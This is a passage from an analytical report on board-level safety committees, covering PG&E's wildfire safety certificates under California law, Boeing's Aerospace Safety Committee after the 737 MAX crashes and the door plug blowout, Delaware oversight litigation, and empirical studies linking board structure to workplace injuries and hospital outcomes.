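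2. The state issues a certificate that lasts 12 months. The CPUC did this at first, and a separate agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety), does it now.
3. If the utility's equipment starts a fire during those months, the CPUC later decides whether the utility acted reasonably and can therefore recover its costs. A utility with a certificate gets the benefit of the doubt. An opponent has to create "a serious doubt" about its conduct before the utility has to prove anything.
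4. If the CPUC decides that the utility acted unreasonably, the utility must repay the Wildfire Fund, but only up to a limit. Without a valid certificate there is no limit, according to Nossaman's *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund*, a law firm's summary.

A utility that met the other six conditions but had no safety committee would lose the whole benefit, which PG&E's later application shows could be large. In November 2025, PG&E asked to recover from customers about $1.59 billion in wildfire costs and $314 million in restoration and emergency costs for the 2019 Kincade Fire and the 2021 Dixie Fire (PG&E's *Notice of Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Application for Review and Recovery* (2025)). The Dixie Fire burned almost a million acres after a tree fell on a PG&E line. PG&E's *2025 Dixie Kincade FAQs* (2025) lists the certificates the company held when the fires started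 among the key factors in its favour. On 13 November 2026, the CPUC published a proposed decision that would authorise PG&E to recover costs from both fires (CPUC's *New Filings* (2026)).

### Who decides what experience is relevant

The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires the committee to be "composed of members with relevant safety experience". Read literally, this is stricter than the CSB's request to BP because every member needs the experience, but it is also much vaguer. The CSB wanted someone who knew refineries and process safety, while California's clause specifies no hazard, qualification or length of service. Campbell's background in gas pipelines is relevant to preventing another San Bruno, but less so to judging which trees might fall on a power line. PG&E's own rules go further than the statute by requiring wildfire, gas, cyber and nuclear expertise for its safety oversight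 committees, according to Fintool's *Kerry Cooper*.

The state judges whether directors' safety experience is relevant from documents that the utility supplies. Energy Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* says that the agency publishes these documents and takes public comments for 30 days, so anyone can challenge a director's credentials. The FAQ describes no interview or other test of what the directors know. The law provides no way to revoke a certificate once the agency has issued it.

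PG&E was bankrupt and on criminal probation when it received its first safety certificate in August 2019, a month after Newsom signed the law. When the state approved the second in January 2021, the responsible official wrote that the company had met the "minimum requirements", according to Utility Dive's *CPUC safety certification eases PG&E access to wildfire insurance fund* (2021). In January 2022, six months after the Dixie Fire began, Energy Safety (2022) issued another and warned that it did not mean PG&E had taken every possible step to prevent fires. The state has since dropped the word "safety" from the certificate's name.

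### The new board and the regulator's ladder

PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020 with another new board. Eleven of its 14 members were new, including Craig Fugate, a former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Campbell stayed on.

The most important condition the CPUC attached to the bankruptcy plan was a six-step enforcement process that began with extra reporting and could end with the loss of PG&E's licence. In April 2021 the CPUC placed the company in the first step because it had not prioritised clearing trees near its most dangerous lines. The CPUC removed PG&E from the process in late 2022.

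The CPUC also wanted metrics that would show when it should act, and PG&E now reports on 32 of them twice a year. PG&E's *Safety and Operational Metrics Report* (2026) shows that the company met its 2025 targets for all 32. But PG&E proposes these targets itself and sets them at levels that would indicate "insufficient progress" or "poor performance", so meeting one means only that PG&E avoided doing badly. A 2025 audit also found significant inaccuracies in eight of the metrics, including the counts of missed patrols and inspections of overhead lines.

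When PG&E's probation ended in January 2022, the judge, William Alsup, called the company "a continuing menace to California". An independent safety monitor, the consulting firm Filsinger Energy Partners, started work that month. It is under contract to PG&E and chooses what to examine in consultation with the CPUC. It reports what it finds but does not recommend solutions.

Fires continued under the new board. The Zogg Fire killed four people in September 2020, and the Dixie Fire followed ten months later. In 2022 the Mosquito Fire burned more than 75,000 acres and dozens of structures. Lutz (2026) reported in *PG&E faces $22M penalty for Mosquito Fire under proposed agreement* that investigators found PG&E had broken state rules on the design, construction and maintenance of overhead lines, and that the company faces a proposed $22 million penalty.

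### What happened to ignitions

The figures below come from Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). The last two columns cover only districts the state classes as having a high fire threat. PG&E must report to the CPUC any ignition that spreads more than a metre.

| Year | All ignitions from PG&E equipment | High-threat districts: spread more than a metre | High-threat districts: burned 100 acres or more |
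|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 565 | 94 | 1 |
| 2015 | 740 | 129 | 1 |
| 2016 | 593 | 122 | 2 |
| 2017 | 855 | 199 | 16 |
| 2018 | 950 | 147 | 2 |
| 2019 | 896 | 116 | 2 |
| 2020 | 957 | 151 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1,382 | 132 | 3 |
| 2022 | 983 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 801 | 64 | 1 |
| 2024 | 1,011 | 95 | 2 |
| 2025 | 879 | 58 | 0 |

PG&E's equipment started about as many fires in 2025 as in 2019, but half as many spread in the places where fire is most dangerous (57 in 2025, by PG&E's own count). From 2023 to 2025, the company's fires injured nobody and destroyed no buildings. Luck played some part in that record, because the largest fire, the Sites Fire of 2024, burned more than 19,000 acres.

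These counts vary greatly from year to year with the weather. To correct for this, PG&E divides the number of reportable ignitions on days of high fire danger by the miles of line exposed to those conditions. This rate fell steadily from 2017 to 2022 and has stayed near its low since. The decline began two years before AB 1054 and three years before the 2020 board.

### Separating the board from everything else

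PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) attributes the recent decline mainly to two ways of cutting power, rather than to the board. In a public safety power shutoff, the company turns lines off before dangerous weather arrives. PG&E estimates that this removes 95% of the risk of a catastrophic fire in extreme conditions. Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings cut power within a tenth of a second of a fault, such as a branch touching a wire. Filsinger Energy Partners put the resulting reduction in ignitions at 65%.

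Burying lines has done less so far because it is slow. PG&E buried 334 miles in 2025, and it estimates that all its work that year to bury, insulate or remove lines reduced wildfire risk by 5.4%.

Cutting the power does not make the equipment sounder. Outages from failed poles more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, from 823 to 2,903, while ignitions from failed poles fell from 80 in 2018 to six in 2025. The monitor is still investigating why. A likely explanation is that poles fail more often but the power is off before a fire can start. Customers also go without power for longer. The average customer lost power for 96 minutes in 2015 and 276 minutes in 2024, which can be dangerous for anyone who depends on medical equipment or an electric water pump. The figure fell to 224 minutes in 2025. PG&E told the monitor that milder weather had helped, although it mentioned "adverse environmental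 conditions" in its wildfire report for the same year.

The criminal probation, which ran from January 2017 to January 2022, is another possible cause. The weather-adjusted rate fell over almost exactly those years, but PG&E also began its shutoffs, went bankrupt and introduced the faster settings in that period, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of these from the totals.

The board may have contributed by accepting the outages. Shutting off power angers customers and politicians, and a director who had managed a dangerous system might have been more willing than a financier to support executives who did it. This is plausible, but the ignition figures cannot confirm it, and PG&E had been moving money from reliability to wildfire prevention since 2017.

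Other findings from the monitor look more like problems a safety committee still needs to address. In June 2021 an inspector reported a badly installed clamp on a power line, due for repair within a year. PG&E rechecked it in 2022, 2023 and 2024, found no change each time and left it in place. In 2025 the clamp failed and started a fire. In substations, PG&E spent $356.9 million on emergency replacements in 2023 and 2024, about twice the approved amount, while underspending on planned ones. It had approval to spend $6.9 million on replacing ageing batteries but spent about $43,000, a gap large enough for a director to question without being an engineer.

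### Southern California Edison and the Eaton Fire

Southern California Edison must meet the same seven conditions and held a certificate when the Eaton Fire started on 7 January 2025. The fire killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles.

On 4 August 2026, after an 18-month investigation, county fire officials reported that electricity had arced twice on an out-of-service Edison transmission tower (ABC News, *Southern California Edison equipment blamed for 2025 Eaton Fire in Los Angeles*, 2026). Burning material fell from the tower, and dry grass and brush below caught fire within 12 seconds. Edison had already acknowledged that its equipment was probably involved. Its chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, responded that the exact mechanism might never be known (Stone, *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton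 Fire sparked*, 2026). In lawsuits, Edison has also blamed local agencies for late evacuation warnings and a shortage of water. The finding is stronger evidence of where the fire started than of whether Edison acted reasonably, which the CPUC will have to decide if the company asks to recover its costs.

PG&E and Edison had the same board requirement but faced different outside pressure. PG&E had been through bankruptcy and criminal probation, and it had its own safety monitor and special enforcement process. From 2023 to 2025, fires started by PG&E's equipment killed no one, while Edison's equipment started one of the deadliest fires in the state's history. This suggests that outside pressure mattered more than the committee. The evidence is weak because it depends heavily on one fire in an extreme windstorm, and PG&E's equipment could have failed in the same wind.

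The Eaton Fire also shows how a committee can overlook a hazard that is missing from its usual figures. Directors normally ask about the lines that carry power. A director with transmission experience might also have asked which disused lines were still standing and whether nearby live lines could induce a current in them. PG&E has since begun work to reduce that risk on its own idle lines.

### Scrutiny or a box to tick

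Energy Safety does not claim that a company with a certificate is safe, or even that it fully complies with its own wildfire plan. Under the law, the certificate can still affect who pays for a fire.

The rule produces some scrutiny. Every quarter, PG&E must report the recommendations its board safety committee made and what happened to the previous ones (PG&E (2025)). If Energy Safety doubts the report, it must audit the matter. BP and Exxon shareholders never received anything this specific. But directors who know the regulator will read their recommendations may prefer to make ones that managers have already agreed to.

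CPUC staff were also sceptical about some of the reforms proposed in the 2017 review. When the commission closed its safety culture investigation in May 2023, it continued to track only 13 recommendations. According to the CPUC's staff report, staff had dropped others because PG&E had completed them, because another programme covered them, or because their effect on safety was likely to be "unclear, indirect, or indeterminate". The CPUC still considers culture important enough to assess, and in January 2025 it adopted a framework for assessing safety culture at all the large utilities (CPUC's *Decision Adopting a Safety Culture Assessment Framework for the Large Investor-Owned Utilities* (2025)).

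Consumer advocates have lately concentrated on money. The CPUC's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, opposed awarding PG&E more than $1 billion in wildfire prevention costs, but the commission approved the award without public discussion, according to RTO Insider's *California PUC Grants PG&E $1B in Wildfire Costs* (2025). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected to a further $456 million rate increase in November 2026, arguing that questions about $2 billion in spending cuts remained unanswered (Court, *Newsom's CPUC Appointees Approve $456 Million PG&E Rate Hike*, 2026). Both complaints bear on the incentive behind the rule, though neither concerns who sits on PG&E's board. The certificate rewards a utility by making a fire cheaper for its shareholders, which weakens one of their reasons for preventing fires. The state accepted that risk because another utility bankruptcy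 would also have hurt fire victims and customers.

The law has mostly been a formality in the choice of directors. PG&E met the requirement within a month and continued to meet it through the Dixie and Mosquito fires. The monitor's visits to poles and substations have revealed more about the company than the certificate has. But the monitor can only report problems such as overdue repairs or unspent budgets, while the directors on the safety committee can press management to act on them.

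## Boeing: a safety committee after two crashes

California requires PG&E to prove every year that it has a board safety committee. Boeing set one up voluntarily in August 2019, five months after the second of two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors, partly because the board had no such committee when the airplanes crashed.

### The crashes and the board's response

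On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Each time, a false reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the airplane's nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Regulators kept the MAX out of service for 20 months, according to Carrier Management.

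Boeing's directors had relied on an audit committee that oversaw risk in general and on Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chairman of the board. In April 2019 they formed a temporary committee to review how the company designed and developed airplanes. In September Boeing (2019) published the committee's recommendations and announced a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee.

The most useful recommendation was to create a safety organisation that would investigate undue pressure on staff and concerns that employees raised anonymously. It would report to the board committee as well as to senior managers, so safety staff could reach directors without going through the chief executive. The board also wanted engineers throughout the company to report to the chief engineer.

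These changes suited the accidents that had just happened because they dealt with engineering, flight decks and pilot training. None specifically concerned how Boeing's factories assembled airplanes, though the permanent committee's remit covered manufacture, production and delivery as well as design.

The committee's first chairman was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and nuclear submarine officer. Lynn Good ran the electricity company Duke Energy, and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. All three knew fields where mistakes can kill people, but none had managed an airplane factory. They had also sat on Boeing's board since 2015 or earlier, so they were correcting arrangements they had previously accepted.

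In October 2019 the board made David Calhoun, another long-serving director, chairman, and Boeing promised to appoint someone with "deep safety experience". Two weeks later, Boeing (2019) named Admiral John Richardson, who had just retired as head of the US Navy and had earlier run its nuclear propulsion programme. Like Skip Bowman at BP, Richardson had long experience controlling a dangerous technology but came from outside the company's industry.

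### The duty of oversight

Delaware's courts developed the duty of oversight from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. He would hold them liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. The settlement he approved created a board compliance committee that had to meet at least four times a year.

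The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Both count as bad faith, so a company's charter can't protect directors from paying damages for them, although it can for carelessness.

Shareholders rarely won such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which was brought after listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. Leo Strine, who had heard the Massey case as a trial judge and was by then Delaware's chief justice, wrote that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine replied that neither showed the board itself had tried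 to monitor food safety.

Boeing's shareholders sued on the same theory, led by the New York State Comptroller, who manages the state's pension fund, and a Colorado pension fund for police and firefighters. On 7 September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss their claim against the directors. Her reasoning closely followed *Marchand*.

| Evidence about the board | Blue Bell | Boeing before the crashes |
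|---|---|---|
| Committee for the main hazard | None for food safety | None for airplane safety |
| Regular discussion | No sign of it in the minutes | No regular time set aside for airplane safety |
| Reporting by managers | No process that required it | No process that required it; managers reported as they saw fit |
| Warnings known to managers | Listeria test results that do not appear in the minutes | Safety concerns that never reached the board |
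| Reliance on regulators | The company had to follow food safety rules | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX |

Zurn inferred from these gaps that the directors had not made a good-faith effort to monitor airplane safety. She also found that they could have failed the other half of the test by ignoring the Lion Air crash, an obvious warning. They first discussed the crash as a group more than three weeks later, on an optional call, and treated it largely as a publicity and business problem. In 2019 Calhoun told journalists that the board had met very quickly after the crash and considered grounding the MAX. Zurn found that the company's records contradicted him, which suggested that the directors knew they should have done both.

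Zurn had to assume the shareholders' allegations were true because the case was at an early stage, and no court ever heard the directors' evidence.

The duty requires a board to make an honest attempt to learn about the company's central dangers and to respond to what it learns, but the attempt need not succeed. In 2022 another judge of the same court dismissed a suit that SolarWinds shareholders had brought against the directors after hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' networks. The shareholders alleged that the board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity, but the directors had assigned the subject to committees, and the judge saw poor oversight rather than bad faith. A committee that meets and keeps minutes therefore protects directors quite well, even if it learns little. Massey's directors had a safety committee, so the case against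 them depended more on the warnings they had ignored.

*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) gives a law firm's advice that boards should oversee critical safety risks and document their work in a form they can show to shareholders. These documents have become more important since March 2025, when Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect a company's records. A company with proper minutes and board papers can now usually withhold directors' emails of the kind that helped Boeing's shareholders make their case.

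### The 2021 settlement

The two sides settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, and a judge approved the terms in early 2022. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the shareholders, called it the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in a Delaware court. The directors' insurers paid the whole sum, according to ISS, a firm that advises shareholders. Because this was a derivative suit, the money left after lawyers' fees went to Boeing, not to the crash victims' families. The settlement was less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion that Boeing had agreed to pay in January 2021 to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA about MCAS.

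The terms that concerned the board were more specific than those Exxon or Massey had accepted:

- Boeing would add a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight within a year.
- At least three directors would have expertise of this kind.
- The chairman would have to be an independent director.
- For five years, an ombudsperson would help employees who raised safety concerns.

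Some of the settlement's terms confirmed changes Boeing had already made. It had separated the roles of chairman and chief executive in 2019 and had required an independent chairman since 2020. When Giambastiani retired in 2021, Boeing elected David Joyce, who had run General Electric's aircraft engine business and understood aerospace manufacturing far better than the committee's first members. Stayce Harris, a former airline pilot and Air Force inspector general, also joined that year. David Gitlin, a former president of the aircraft parts maker Collins Aerospace, joined in 2022 and best fits the settlement's requirement. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* described the board's lack of such backgrounds during the MAX's certification as a shortcoming. Boeing had largely corrected this by 2022.

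The FAA delegates much of its certification work to more than 1,000 Boeing employees, who approve designs and inspect airplanes on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. These employees might have to refuse an approval that the company badly wants. The Columbian reported that the ombudsperson would handle their complaints. But the ombudsperson reported to the chief aerospace safety officer, who reported to the chief engineer, so an engineer complaining about senior management was still using a channel that management ran.

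### A door plug without bolts

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high blew out of its side. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and nobody was sitting in the two seats beside the hole.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, traced the failure to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (NTSB, 2025). Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upward. In September 2023 workers removed them and opened the plug so that a supplier could replace five faulty rivets nearby. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have triggered an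 inspection once the plug was back in place, but nobody created one. The next day workers closed the plug without reinstalling the bolts, and nobody inspected it. The plug then moved upward by fractions of an inch on each flight until it came loose.

The specialists who normally opened and closed door plugs were not working when the plug was closed, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). The investigators also found that the instructions for removing parts were long and unclear, on-the-job training was insufficient, and Boeing had not adjusted properly as its workforce became less experienced. Boeing had a documented history of trouble with these instructions going back at least ten years. It had repeatedly tried to fix the problem, and the FAA had accepted fixes that did not work.

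Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the same weaknesses could just as easily have produced other defects and perhaps other accidents. Airlines that inspected their MAX 9s after the blowout found loose bolts on several.

The NTSB also examined Boeing's safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and reducing hazards before they cause an accident. The FAA had accepted the system in 2020. The NTSB found that the system was inadequate in the two years before the blowout and did not identify such risks in advance.

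### What employees told the expert panel

Congress had ordered a separate review of Boeing after the MAX crashes. The review panel included experts from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and elsewhere. They began work in March 2023, ten months before the blowout, and reported in February 2024. They held more than 250 interviews, analysed seven surveys and read more than 4,000 pages of company documents. Their report, published as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, describes a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture.

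By the time of the panel's review, Boeing had opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, created the post of chief aerospace safety officer in 2021 and trained every employee in the new safety system. But many employees could not explain what the system was for. The manuals were complex and kept changing, and one revision between 2022 and 2023 listed its changes only as "Major Rewrite". Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure what they had learned.

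Employees did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous and preferred to report problems to their managers. That can be the quickest way to get something fixed, but managers did not consistently enter these reports in the safety system, and the panel could not confirm that managers resolved them systematically. A manager who decided someone's pay could also end up investigating that person's complaint.

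Boeing had better protected the engineers and inspectors who worked on the FAA's behalf by moving their organisation away from the business units. Some still said that, after raising concerns, they had been given new assignments they had not requested. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the protections worked, Boeing supplied none.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). When the NTSB met in June 2025 to adopt its own findings, its members raised the same gap between Boeing's executives and its other employees. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that they wanted everyone at the company to understand the safety plan as well as the executives did.

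### What the committee could have known

It is hard to tell how much of this the Aerospace Safety Committee knew. The panel interviewed one director, and its published observations about the board rely on Boeing's 2023 proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting. A non-disclosure agreement kept Boeing's confidential papers out of the report. The NTSB focused on the factory and the FAA.

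The way employees reported concerns suggests that the committee had an incomplete picture. If most of them went to a manager who did not record what they said, figures from the safety system would have understated the problems. The missing figures on the protection of delegated engineers are more revealing, because either Boeing withheld them from a panel that Congress had created, or nobody had collected them and the committee had never insisted on it. The panel concluded that Boeing was not actively checking whether these measures worked. It recommended that Boeing add safety feedback from outside organisations to the system and share the results with the committee.

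Boeing's directors had reason to worry about the Renton factory, where the bolts were later left out, even without a perfect reporting system. In December 2019 Ed Pierson, a former senior manager there, testified publicly to a congressional committee that he had urged Boeing in 2018 to halt the 737 line because exhausted workers and late parts were endangering quality. He had also written to the board. Boeing had created its safety committee, whose remit included production, four months before he testified.

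Executive pay is a more direct test of the committee's influence, because the committee advised on which safety measures should count towards bonuses. In 2022 product safety accounted for about 4.3% of the annual award, whereas safety had typically counted for 30% at BP's refineries. Boeing's executives also had to complete safety training to qualify for their long-term awards, which is a very easy target.

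### What has changed since the blowout

The FAA responded within three weeks by limiting Boeing to 38 new 737s a month. The limit directly affected revenue, because airlines pay most of an airplane's price on delivery. In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42.

In March 2024 Calhoun, who had replaced Muilenburg as chief executive in January 2020, announced that he would leave. Kellner, an original member of the safety committee who had become the board's chairman, decided not to stand for re-election. Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit* noted that Calhoun had been a director since 2009, so he had overseen the MAX from its development through both crashes. Kelly Ortberg, an engineer who had run the aerospace supplier Rockwell Collins, took over in August 2024. Homendy said in June 2025 that Ortberg had made many safety improvements but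 that Boeing needed to do more, according to OPB (2025).

Boeing also changed its bonuses so that safety and quality together make up 60% of the annual score in its commercial airplanes unit. The 4% for 2022 covered product safety alone, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the increase is still large. In December 2025 Boeing finished buying Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the 737's fuselage and had installed the door plug before the fuselage reached Renton. Boeing can now control that work directly, and its safety committee has Spirit's factories to oversee as well.

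Boeing's revised *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) adds certification to the committee's stated purpose. It keeps the wording of the *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) that requires at least three independent directors with relevant expertise only "to the extent possible".

Some of the old pressures remained after the reforms. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for hundreds of alleged quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's delegated inspectors to approve a 737 MAX that the inspector thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The ombudsperson's programme was supposed to protect people in this position. Even so, the FAA decided the same month that Boeing had improved enough to resume issuing some of its own airworthiness certificates,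 the final approval each airplane needs before delivery.

The criminal case ended with less outside supervision than prosecutors had once wanted. The 2021 agreement, which had spared Boeing a trial on condition that it improved its compliance, was due to expire two days after the door plug blew out. In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement, which the company disputed. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor for three years, but a judge rejected the deal, partly because of how the government planned to choose the monitor. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. It had to hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he doubted that the agreement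 would hold Boeing sufficiently accountable. Some victims' relatives appealed.

### Whether four years was long enough

Boeing's defenders can point out that the committee was only four years old when the workers left out the bolts. For much of that time the MAX was grounded or the pandemic had nearly stopped air travel, and many experienced employees retired. The safety management system and the ombudsperson were even newer. The panel quoted James Reason, a leading scholar of industrial accidents, who wrote that a safety culture "emerges gradually" from persistent practical work. A director also could not have known about one missing record in one factory.

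This is a good defence of how slowly Boeing's culture changed, but it is less convincing about the bolts. The instructions for removing parts had caused trouble since before the committee existed, and rewriting a confusing document does not take four years. The committee could have asked managers to list every problem that had recurred after they reported it fixed. Repeated audit findings at BP's refineries had already shown why that question matters. If the committee asked it and got an honest answer, the directors should have known that the removal process was failing. If they never asked, adding more aerospace experts to the board had not produced the scrutiny it was meant to.

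Nobody outside Boeing can say which happened without seeing the minutes. Either way, the committee seems to have concentrated on the hazards that caused the first two accidents, much as BP's board concentrated on refineries before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The redesigned MCAS has not caused another crash.

The speed of the changes in 2024 also weakens the argument about time. The committee had been able to advise on bonuses since 2019, yet three years later product safety still counted for only about 4% of the bonus formula. Boeing overhauled the formula within about three months of the blowout, while the FAA was limiting its production.

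## Studies across many companies

Nobody can observe how Boeing's factories would have performed without a board safety committee, but researchers can partly get around this by comparing many companies whose boards differ. Large samples also include companies that never had a disaster. The histories of BP, Massey and Boeing leave out any safety director who prevented an accident, because a prevented accident doesn't lead to an investigation.

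No published study appears to isolate designated safety directors and measure whether their companies become safer, so the gap that Ebbevi and colleagues found remains. Among the 80 studies that the Lloyd's Register Foundation reviewed, the only randomised trial tested leadership training for small business owners and senior leaders. Their companies' written safety policies improved, but after a year employees did not report better safety leadership. Most of the other studies looked for correlations. Board researchers have mainly examined independence, committees on social responsibility, and directors' backgrounds.

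### Independent directors

In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring most of a listed company's directors to be independent. Some companies had to change their boards, while others already complied. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang used this difference as a natural experiment, described in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). They measured the change in injury rates at the companies that had to adjust and subtracted the change at the others. This removes any trend the two groups shared, such as a shift to safer machinery.

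Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say* describes a study of 377 companies from 1996 to 2008, 88 of which had to change their boards. Injuries and illnesses at the affected companies fell by 9 to 10% of the average rate, relative to the comparison group. The chance of a workplace breaking federal safety rules fell by 17%. The affected companies also spent more on safety relative to their sales and assets, and were more likely to put safety targets in the chief executive's contract.

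The gains were concentrated at companies with many long-term, employee-friendly investors. Guo and Wang think independent directors care about their reputations with shareholders, so they invest in safety where shareholders want it. Massey fits this account, since most of its directors were independent but its investors could profit even after 29 miners died.

One weakness is that the affected companies started with nearly 4.4 more injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year than the comparison companies. The method accounts for a constant gap between the groups, but not for a gap that narrowed for some other reason.

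*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper presented at an accounting conference in January 2022, reached the opposite conclusion. It used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened American corporate governance, and found that companies that moved to independent boards had more injuries and became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. The paper had noted beforehand that outside directors might focus on short-term earnings. Two teams studying the same wave of reform disagree about both injuries and pay, so neither result is a secure basis for policy.

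### Committees on social responsibility

*Corporate Social Responsibility Committee* (Chu, Li and Zou, 2025) is the largest study of board committees. It covers committees that oversee a company's effects on workers, communities and the environment. The full sample contains 18,643 listed companies in 71 countries from 2002 to 2018, but the injury analysis uses only about 10,000 company-years (one company observed for one year).

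Chu and colleagues compared each company with itself before and after it formed a committee, allowing for changes in factors such as size, profits, debts, investment and board membership. Injuries, including fatal ones, were 5 to 8% lower in the three years after a company voluntarily created a committee. The first-year estimate is imprecise, with a 95% margin of error running from roughly an 11% fall to no change, but the third-year estimate is firmer. The findings held when the researchers matched each company that formed a committee with a similar one in the same country and industry that never did.

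Other results make it less likely that expert scrutiny explains the fall in injuries. Members of these committees were barely more likely than the board as a whole to have relevant expertise (19% against 18%). The fall was not significantly larger in industries where social issues matter most. The researchers also got similar results with a narrower definition that left out committees identified only by words such as "safety" or "compliance", so the study provides little evidence about safety committees in particular.

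The researchers found no significant improvement in India and South Africa, which required companies to form such committees. That should worry legislators who want to copy California's rule for utilities. Companies that form a committee voluntarily may already intend to improve, which may not be true of companies that are required to form one. Chu and colleagues caution that other features of the two countries could explain the result.

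Bentley, Farr-Warton and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders*, found a similar association among Australia's 200 largest listed companies between 2009 and 2021. Companies with a social responsibility committee had 0.68 fewer lost-time injuries per million hours worked than those without one. The analysis covered 680 company-years and controlled for company size, finances and high-risk industries. Companies that tied executives' pay to environmental and social results had 1.27 fewer injuries per million hours than those that did not.

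These figures deserve little weight. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in injury rates. It also estimated that companies in high-risk industries such as mining and construction had almost one fewer injury per million hours than other companies. Those companies may manage safety better because they have to, but differences in what companies count and publish could also produce this result.

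### Directors' records and authority

The closest evidence on directors' expertise concerns pollution. In *Director appointments, boardroom networks, and firm environmental performance*, Chen, De Silva and Slechten followed 2,877 American companies and their 18,941 industrial facilities from 2000 to 2017. They judged each director by how many of the facilities that director had recently overseen, at any company, released toxic chemicals. Facilities overseen by directors with cleaner records released less and recycled or treated more of their waste.

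Clean companies may attract directors with clean records. To address this, Chen and colleagues looked at companies whose boards had not changed and whose own pollution records were stable. When another company on whose board a director also sits becomes cleaner, the director's record improves for reasons outside the first company. The first company's facilities then tended to release less pollution too. This suggests that directors carry useful knowledge between companies, and the study's design is stronger than that of most research on boards. But the study measured routine releases, many of them legal, and a plant can keep these low while neglecting the valves that prevent explosions.

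A director's authority within the board may also matter. Wowak, Son and Post studied 266 American companies from 2002 to 2011, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business. They found that the link between female directors and later workplace safety was stronger when women held powerful positions on key committees. If the same is true of safety experts, a director who joined a committee that someone else chaired, as John Steele did at Exxon, would have less effect than one who chaired it.

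### Hospital boards

Hospitals are easier to study because deaths and complications are common enough for researchers to compare hospitals within a few years. Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, surveyed more than 700 chairs of American hospital boards. Few reported any dedicated training in quality. When the results first appeared, O'Reilly (2009) reported that only 44% of boards made quality one of their top two criteria for judging the chief executive. According to HealthLeaders, hospitals whose boards gave quality priority scored better on national measures of care.

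In an earlier survey, Jiang and colleagues asked chief executives and presidents at 490 American hospitals what their boards did. The table shows some of the results, as reported in the review *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*. The care score combines 20 measures of treatment. The mortality score adjusts for how ill patients were, and a lower score is better.

| Board practice | Care score, with and without | Mortality score, with and without |
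|---|---|---|
| Has a quality committee | 83.8% and 80.2% | 6.2 and 7.9 |
| Puts quality on the meeting agenda | 83.2% and 78.5% | 6.5 and 8.6 |
| Sets strategic goals for quality | 82.8% and 80.3% | 6.6 and 7.9 |
| Judges senior executives partly on quality | 83.1% and 80.4% | 6.6 and 7.6 |
| Hears about corrective action after harmful events | 82.5% and 81.8% | 7.0 and 6.6 |

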